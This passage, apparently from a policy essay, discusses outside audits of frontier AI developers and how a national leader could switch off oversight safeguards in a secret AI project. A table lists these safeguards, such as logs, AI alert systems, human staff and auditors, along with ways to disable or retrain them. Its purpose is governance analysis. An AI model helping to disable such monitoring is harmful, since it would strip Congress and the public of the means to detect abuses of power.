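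Outside auditors could watch a project without joining its staff, and METR's work shows the value and limits of this. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said that if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the company's view that automated research posed very low catastrophic risk, but other evidence led it to agree. An outside reviewer can evidently criticize a company that gives it access.

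What the public learns is less certain. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR said it had noted any redactions important to its conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a right to remove private information from the November report and took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported him saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, and a classified project would have even stronger grounds for cutting a public report.

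Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. They would be closer to real witnesses than reviewers who visit for a few weeks. But in a secret government project, the agency would decide which evaluators received clearances and could revoke them.

### What a leader could switch off

Most of these safeguards work only while the people in charge allow them to. The table shows what a leader who wanted to hide an abuse could do without anyone else's agreement.

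| Safeguard | What the leader could do | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Stop keeping them, or limit who reads them | A law that gives an outside office its own copy |
| AI systems that send alerts | Retrain them not to | Independent tests of every new version |
| Minimum human staff | Drop the rule, or fill the posts with loyalists | A statute, and appointments that he does not control |
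| Outside auditors | End their access, or cut their report | A legal right of access, and an uncut report to Congress |
| Contract terms between a developer and the government | Press the other side to change them | Several suppliers, none of which the government can easily replace |

Contract terms look like the hardest to remove because neither side can rewrite them alone, so Forethought puts considerable weight on them. But they help least in Nadia's case, a centralized project in which the government directs the training itself. If the government owns the model, there may be no second party to refuse.

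Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but thinks they would still prevent some coups. Many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose, and removing safeguards takes effort and a public excuse. This argument is plausible for an executive who is merely tempted, but less reassuring about a President who already has a reason to keep a project secret and can cite national security to justify each change.

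While a project still has hundreds of engineers, an instruction to switch off the logs has to pass through people who may object or report it. Once AI runs the logging system, the leader can give that instruction to the AI. Congress would therefore have to secure outside access to the records before the project automated the engineers' jobs, because afterwards there might be nobody inside to report that the records were gone.
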